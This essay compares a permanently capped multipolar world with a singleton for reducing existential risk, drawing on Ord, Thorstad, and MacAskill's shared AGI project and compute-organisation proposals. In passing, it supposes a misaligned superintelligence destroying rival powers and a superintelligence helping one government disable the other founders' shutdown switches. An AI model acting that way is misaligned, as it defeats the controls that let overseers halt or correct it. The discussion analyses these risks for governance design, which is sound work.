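The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post, quotes his example from *The Precipice* (2020). At a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord compares this to living within a budget, since each generation uses up part of a limited total of risk.

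Ord thinks the risk is much higher now, at about one in six this century. In a passage quoted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he calls the situation unsustainable and expects it to be settled within the next few centuries. The time of perils hypothesis is the view that risk is high now but will soon become very low.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r*. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is only four if the risk is 20 per cent. Removing all of this century's risk would add just one more, because later centuries would still be as dangerous. So people who think the risk is high can't also claim that reducing it now is enormously valuable, unless they expect it to fall soon.

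The risk would have to fall quickly and a long way. Suppose it is 20 per cent a century, and someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk is 0.01 per cent a century afterwards, Thorstad's formula makes the cut worth 160 centuries. If it lasts fifty centuries instead, the cut is worth about a tenth of one century, since humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

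The strongest case for a singleton is a time of perils hypothesis, in which rivalry is the peril and the singleton ends it. Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could put civilisation under a single entity able to manage these risks, but he sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. His argument therefore doesn't refute the case for a singleton, but it does show that the singleton would have to deal with nearly all the serious risks for a very long time.

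Matthew Rendall, who had already criticised Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), thinks this might happen. In a second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors could end the other risks for good. He gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that a singleton, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he had chosen 5 per cent, Rendall said the figure was his subjective judgement.

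### What could lower the risk among several powers

Growing richer is one way the hazard rate might fall, and it doesn't obviously require a singleton. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society that can give up some consumption to make its technology safer. Poor people accept dangerous technologies because they need what those technologies produce. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they sacrifice more for safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If extra consumption loses value fast enough, civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely.

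In their main example, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, eventually halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. But the example assumes a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone, which a capped world doesn't have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling in this way.

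We can adapt the example to five equal powers, each of which causes a fifth of the danger and counts only the harm to its own people. By the same formulas, these powers start making sacrifices for safety about 55 years later than the planner would, and the chance of survival falls to roughly 25 per cent. The hazard rate still eventually declines towards zero, so selfishness makes long survival much less likely but not impossible.

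A singleton that has a 20 per cent chance of being terrible, and otherwise acts like the planner, would survive with probability 0.80 × 0.65, or 52 per cent. That is about twice the chance for five powers that ignore one another. But five powers that made and kept an agreement to act like the planner would have a 65 per cent chance, so the comparison depends heavily on how well capped powers can coordinate.

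Thorstad doubts that greater unity would do enough. Several countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so merging all countries into one would make such a government's stake in human survival at most twenty times as large. With five equally populous powers, the factor is five. This does limit what a singleton gains by caring about everyone, but a singleton could also force people to take precautions, which a well-meaning government with no power over its rivals can't do.

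Ord has two further doubts about the growth mechanism. First, he thinks the worst dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which better technology directly raises the hazard rate, answers this criticism, which he made of an earlier draft. Second, he thinks safety research can create dangers of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and he thinks researching one would be a bad idea. Such a project would be particularly awkward for rival powers, because each might see another's system as a weapon.

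Governments also have reasons to spend too little on safety. Andrew Leigh discusses two in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026): much of the benefit goes to future generations, and much goes to other countries. Still, a government needn't care about the distant future to do more than it does now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, since the people a government would save include its own citizens. This is encouraging for a capped world, because each power could act on such reasons without waiting for a treaty.

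Rivalry can overwhelm those reasons if there are too many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AGI and finds a critical market size above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers can help in some settings, which favours a singleton. Ways for competitors to commit to restraint can also help, and a capped world could use them.

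Ord suggests that there may be only a limited number of dangerous inventions, so the risk from new ones would fall as fewer remained to be made. This might happen under either arrangement. It would help with what Rendall calls transition risks, which people face once, such as the first superintelligence, but not with state risks, which last as long as the situation that causes them. Rivals with nuclear weapons, for example, could still go to war centuries after the last new invention.

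Freezing technology early would be a poor substitute for reaching its natural limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if existing weapons carry a constant risk, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. A cap on shares of power lets everyone grow together, but powers that enforced it by blocking new technology could trap themselves at a dangerous stage.

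A capped world also has the advantage of spare copies. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, compares two ways for something to last, being many and being smart. Suppose someone keeps data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year. If they start with one drive, add another every year and replace any that fail, the data has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If there is even a small constant chance each year of a fire that destroys them all, the data is certain to be lost eventually.

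Five capped powers are good backups for one another against a stupid policy or a local tyranny, but not against an engineered pandemic or a misaligned superintelligence, which could destroy all five. Settling other planets might make them more independent, but Thorstad doubts that this would help soon enough. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably defeat a few Martian colonists too. A second planet would help most against natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from those at only one in ten thousand per century.

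Eubanks argues that a singleton, which has no spare copies, has to keep getting better at predicting danger because it can't learn from a fatal mistake. He links the problem of a singleton that can change itself to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A singleton run by AI would similarly have no general way to predict what every revision of its software would do. It could restrict itself to changes that it could check, but this limit on prediction is a reason to doubt that its later hazard rate would be exactly zero.

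### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured any of these rates. The 0.1 per cent comes from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which used it as a yearly chance of extinction when deciding how much weight to give the future. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and specialists put it at 6. If we spread each estimate evenly over the period it covers, and compare it with a singleton that has an 80 per cent chance of lasting success, the results differ widely:

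| Estimate of extinction risk | Yearly rate | Years until the singleton is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | 0.01% | 2,200 |
| Superforecasters | 0.013% | 1,700 |
| Specialists | 0.08% | 280 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 223 |
| Ord (all existential risks) | 0.18% | 120 |

These judgements are about the world people expect, and a working cap could make that world safer or more dangerous. The 20 per cent figure for the singleton is no better founded.

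Uncertainty about the annual rate affects the chance of long-term survival, because it links the risk in one year to the risk in the next. Suppose Stern and Ng are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of the two survival probabilities, about 18 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Ng is right. Using the average of their rates, 0.055 per cent, would wrongly give a chance of 0.4 per cent. If the two are equally likely to be right, the capped world's chance of survival falls below the singleton's after about 440 years.

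The dangers of the two arrangements also share causes. If nobody can make superintelligence safe, it may destroy capped powers and a singleton alike. If the leading governments are ruthless, a war between them is more likely, and so is a tyranny by whichever one wins. An advocate of either arrangement therefore has to judge both under the same assumptions about AI safety and about governments.

Finally, the model treats a terrible singleton as being as bad as extinction. Ord counts both as existential catastrophes, and *AI acceleration* describes his "world in chains", a global tyranny so complete that resistance is impossible. But people may reasonably disagree about which is worse. Suppose a year of a good future is worth 1 and a year after extinction is worth 0. If a year under the tyranny is worth 0.5, because most lives in it are still worth living, the singleton's expected value is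 0.9 and it overtakes the cap after about 105 years. If such a year is worth −1, overtaking the cap takes about 511 years. At −4, the singleton's expected value is zero and it never overtakes the cap, so anyone who thinks tyranny is that bad should prefer the cap however long it has to last.

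## Arrangements between a capped world and a full singleton

In a permanently capped world, someone has to stop the strongest power from growing past its limit. If the other powers can always do this together, they act as one agency on that matter. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough that they might count as a limited one.

### Is an enforced cap already a singleton?

Bostrom's two tests for a singleton are whether it can prevent threats to its supremacy and whether it controls its domain. An enforced cap partly passes both. The most obvious threat to a cap is a member that tries to outgrow the rest, and the enforcers exist to stop it. They also take away whatever a power gains above its limit, in effect a 100 per cent tax on growth past that point, and they can forbid two countries from merging.

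The enforcers wouldn't need a central government to count as a singleton, since Bostrom says even a self-enforcing moral code can be one. Capped powers would be following something like such a code if they traded freely with everyone who obeyed the limit and united against anyone who didn't.

However, such a code must also be prescriptive enough to coordinate world society, and a cap only forbids exceeding a limit on power. Five powers could all obey the cap while following incompatible policies on pathogens, or while fighting a war that left each of them below the limit. A pathogen that killed everyone would end the cap, just as a conqueror would, but the enforcers would have no authority over pathogens. A cap directly addresses only one of the four coordination problems on Bostrom's list, that of a single group gaining a decisive lead.

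The answer also depends on how the powers enforce the limit. If each decides for itself whether a rival has broken it, and the others usually join in out of self-interest, the result is a balance of power with an agreed limit, and nobody makes decisions for the whole. But if a joint inspectorate's findings bind every member, including the accused, and members must supply the force to carry them out, then one body has the final say on whether a member has broken the limit. It is reasonable to call that a limited singleton, though it lacks most of the control over taxes and territory that Bostrom has in mind.

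A cap with binding enforcement includes a common agency, so advocates of a singleton can't object that a cap rules one out. Such a cap also carries the dangers of a common agency, since someone might capture the inspectorate. The remaining disagreement is about how much the agency may do and who controls it.

### An agency for weapons and conquest only

The smallest useful agency would inspect for weapons of mass destruction and stop its members from conquering one another. The members would control it by vote and keep all other powers. Bostrom warns against assuming that any singleton must be rigid, meddlesome and always seeking more power, like the worst large bureaucracies. He accepts that some would be, and that the harm from an extra layer of government could outweigh the gains from better coordination.

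The agency would need some force of its own, but a cap would limit how much it could have. Suppose five members each hold 20 per cent of the world's power and give the agency 18 per cent of their own power. The agency then holds 18 per cent of the total and each member 16.4. If the stronger side always wins, the agency can defeat any one member while staying under a 20 per cent ceiling. Any two members, with 32.8 per cent between them, can defeat the agency, so it can't rule the world alone. If one member secretly captured the agency, that member would control 34.4 per cent, and the other four could still resist it. If two members captured it, they would control 50.8 per cent and could defeat the other three.

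This agency meets Bostrom's standard for a singleton only in combination with the members that stay loyal to it. It could prevent most wars and remove much of the reason for racing, but it would do nothing about value erosion. It would also let one member grow far richer than the others peacefully, so it would work better alongside a cap than in place of one.

The agency would probably struggle to define "weapon", because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a pathogen, and the same AI can run a port or plan an invasion. A narrow definition would miss some weapons, while a broad one would let the agency inspect and eventually regulate most of the economy. The members would then have a full singleton that they never voted for.

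### A shared AGI project

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar ask what kind of AGI project would be best if the first one might become a world government. One model is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its interim terms gave the United States most of the votes, but the permanent terms that took effect in 1973 ended that majority.

Forethought's draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would promise not to train any AI using more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the treaty's AGI project approved. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise manage. MacAskill hopes this would give the project a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

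Major decisions, including releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need the support of six of the nine founders and two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed. Nothing could pass if the United States opposed it, and any four founders could block a major decision.

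The founders would also have physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so nobody could unlock it without six of them.

MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's votes in advance because AGI might let populations grow very quickly, through digital citizens or children raised by robots. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. But they admit that fixed votes could become very unfair too. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes,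 and one grows tenfold, each citizen of the larger country has a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other. Fixed shares of power under a permanent cap would have the same problem.

Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they trained no frontier models without permission and attacked no member. Those that broke either condition would lose all trade related to AI.

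This design would end racing among the members and make it harder for one leader to control superintelligence alone. However, the project might hold far more power than any cap would allow, so a country would have to choose between the project and a cap. Wiblin told MacAskill that some people found the plan dystopian, and MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" between it and his wish to spread power. He defended it mainly as an improvement on the purely American project that he thinks would otherwise be likely.

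The most dangerous moment would probably be the move from interim to permanent terms. The United States could veto changes to any terms that suited it, and half of the computers would be on its soil. The other founders could threaten to switch everything off, but a superintelligence that had come to obey the American government might help that government disable the switches first. Intelsat's members made the same move peacefully, but none of them could have used a satellite network to rule the others.

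### A compute organisation that states can halt

Under another proposal, an international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there, but states could stop it. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951, partly so that France and West Germany couldn't secretly arm against each other. The Community had a strong executive, but some decisions needed the approval of national ministers, and an assembly could dismiss the executive.

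If a state broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best AI models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. The organisation itself could use advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and disease. A minority of the member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason. Such bombing resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that everyone would agree on the targets beforehand.

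The states would have much less reason to race, because none would have AI that the others lacked. They would also face less pressure to hand their armies and ministries over to machines just to keep up.

The 30 per cent rule makes needed shutdowns more likely, but also needless ones. Suppose the organisation has ten members, and each independently has an even chance of voting for a shutdown in a real emergency. If three votes are enough, the shutdown happens about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent if it takes six. But if each member also has a 10 per cent chance per year of voting for a needless shutdown, a three-vote threshold would lead to a needless shutdown in about 7 per cent of years, compared with about once in 7,000 years for a six-vote threshold.

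A needless shutdown might be only a nuisance at first. Once hospitals and power grids depended on the organisation's AI, a shutdown could kill people, and any three members could extract almost any concession by threatening to shut it down. So the switches would become harder to use as the AI became more useful. The missiles would also stop being a threat if the AI learned to shoot them down.

Better algorithms would also make control harder by reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, it would be 1/243 of today's level after five years. An organisation set up to supervise a few giant data centres would have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips, possibly including those in ordinary offices, or accept that dangerous AI could run elsewhere.

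### How much protection a coalition gives

The shared project and the compute organisation both rely on members to restrain one another. MacAskill told Wiblin that any one democracy has "a reasonable chance" of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that even five democracies are unlikely to all do so. He gives no figure, but if each of five members independently has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five turn authoritarian is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The chance that a majority does is about 6 per cent.

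But democracies sometimes fail together. Several European democracies collapsed between the world wars, and AI might give would-be autocrats everywhere the same new tools at about the same time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared crisis, and each member has an 80 per cent chance of turning authoritarian if the crisis happens and about a 13 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each member's overall risk is still 20 per cent.

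| How the members' risks are related | All five turn | Three or more turn | At least one turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |
| A shared crisis is possible | 3.3% | 11% | 56% |
| All turn or none do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The possibility of a crisis makes it about a hundred times as likely that all five members turn, and it nearly doubles the chance that a majority do. If the members always turn together, five give no more protection than one.

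The voting rules matter too. The United States could settle ordinary decisions alone in Forethought's project, so the chance of an authoritarian government controlling them would be 20 per cent, the same as in a purely American project. Authoritarian control of major decisions would require six founders, including the United States, to become authoritarian, and the chance of that is about 0.2 per cent if the risks are independent. The project's safety would therefore depend heavily on which decisions counted as major.

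MacAskill also thinks that joining a coalition would make each member less likely to turn authoritarian. When several governments write an AI's instructions together, each has an interest in forbidding it to help another country's leader overthrow democracy. If this halved each member's risk to 10 per cent, the chance of a majority turning authoritarian would fall to 0.9 per cent. The argument is persuasive if leaders want the other members to stay democratic, but those who hope to seize power themselves might prefer to let one another do as they like at home.

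The choice of members also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought that a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. Only 31 per cent agreed in the countries most likely to join their project, which is one reason they prefer a coalition of democracies to a global body. A cap can't be limited to democracies, because it has to cover every great power.

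### The American union before the Civil War

Daniel Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995) describes a historical example of a middle way between rivalry and central rule. Deudney argues that anarchy leaves states open to attack by one another, while hierarchy leaves people open to despotism at home. He calls a third possibility "negarchy", a structure in which the parts restrain one another with none in command. His example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The union had no monopoly of legitimate force, so it was not a full state, but its members were not fully independent either.

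According to The National Interest's *In Our Own Image*, the federal government had only a few powers, mainly over war, diplomacy and foreign trade. Its army was very small, and the states' militias held most of the military strength. So it was rather like the agency for weapons and conquest, except that the members kept nearly all the force.

The union under the Constitution lasted 72 years, with a crisis about every ten years that threatened to break it up. The most dangerous quarrels were over slavery. Politicians often admitted new states in pairs, one that allowed slavery and one that banned it, so that neither side could outvote the other in the Senate. This worked a little like a cap on each side's share of power, and it failed as the country grew. Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859, making eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Southern leaders saw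 little chance of recovering their position unless slavery expanded into the Caribbean.

Eleven states then seceded, chiefly to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The quarrel had some features of the commitment problem behind preventive wars. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but Southern leaders had less reason to trust such promises as the free states grew stronger. After the war the union was much more centralised, and Americans began to treat "the United States" as singular rather than plural.

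While it lasted, the balance also helped keep millions of people enslaved. A cap that guaranteed the independence of all powers might likewise protect whatever the worst of them did at home.

One union can't show how long such arrangements usually last. An ocean separated this one from Europe's great powers, and its founders shared a language and similar institutions. Deudney accepts that its origins depended partly on time and place, but he thinks it may hold lessons for the European Union and the control of nuclear weapons. Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that it could work internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*.

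The National Interest gives a more hopeful account and treats the alliances the United States built after the Second World War as a second system of the same kind. They have lasted longer than the first union did, without a major war between members. But one member was far stronger than the others, which a permanent cap would forbid.

### Review dates and amendments

MacAskill compares his approach to the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. He wants to establish a way of making decisions that leaves room for experiment and doesn't settle the outcome in advance. A cap with a review date or an amendment rule would apply the same idea. Members could replace a measure of power that new technology had made useless, or allow two democracies to unite.

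They could also respond to an emergency. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn that recommends "conditional stabilization". This means keeping the ability to establish a singleton or intensive global surveillance in case the world needs either.

The Roman Republic could similarly appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis. For about three centuries the dictators gave up their power as expected. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no time limit, and by 44 BC Julius Caesar held it for life.

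A rule for changing the cap also gives the members something new to fight over. If the cap expires unless everyone renews it, the power that would gain most from its expiry can end it by refusing. If each of five members independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only 77 per cent of the time. With a review every 20 years, such a cap would last about 88 years on average. A cap that continues unless the members vote to change it would be safer.

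They would then have to decide how many votes an amendment should need. In the table, each of five members independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment and a 20 per cent chance of supporting a harmful one. The members meet every 20 years, and someone proposes a harmful amendment each time.

| Votes needed | Good amendment passes at a given review | A harmful amendment passes within 1,000 years |
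|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 95% |
| Four of five | 74% | 29% |
| All five | 33% | 2% |

The risk from repeated reviews accumulates like a yearly risk of catastrophe, so a voting rule that looks cautious at one meeting may not be over a thousand years. Unanimity is the best rule if the members can wait, since a good amendment still has an 86 per cent chance of passing within five reviews. But a member with a veto can sell its consent. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel its work, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. By 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

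Giving members votes in proportion to their power would be especially risky. Under a 30 per cent cap, three powers with 30 per cent each could outvote a fourth with 10, raise the cap to a third and divide the fourth power's share. One vote per member would not prevent this unless the fourth had a veto.

Members could make amendments less dangerous by phasing them in, because sudden shifts in power are more likely to cause wars than gradual ones. If a ceiling rose from 30 to 40 per cent at one point a year, rivals would have ten years to adjust. They could also use that time to prepare for a fight, but nobody would have to strike immediately.

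An amendment that permits a singleton needs more caution than other amendments. Members that raise a ceiling to 35 per cent and regret it may be able to lower it again, but if they abolish it and one power comes to rule the others, they may never get another vote that matters. It would make sense to require four votes out of five for changes that members could later undo, and all five for a change that they couldn't. Even a veto protects a member only while that member can safely use it, and a power already strong enough to threaten the others may not need their votes.
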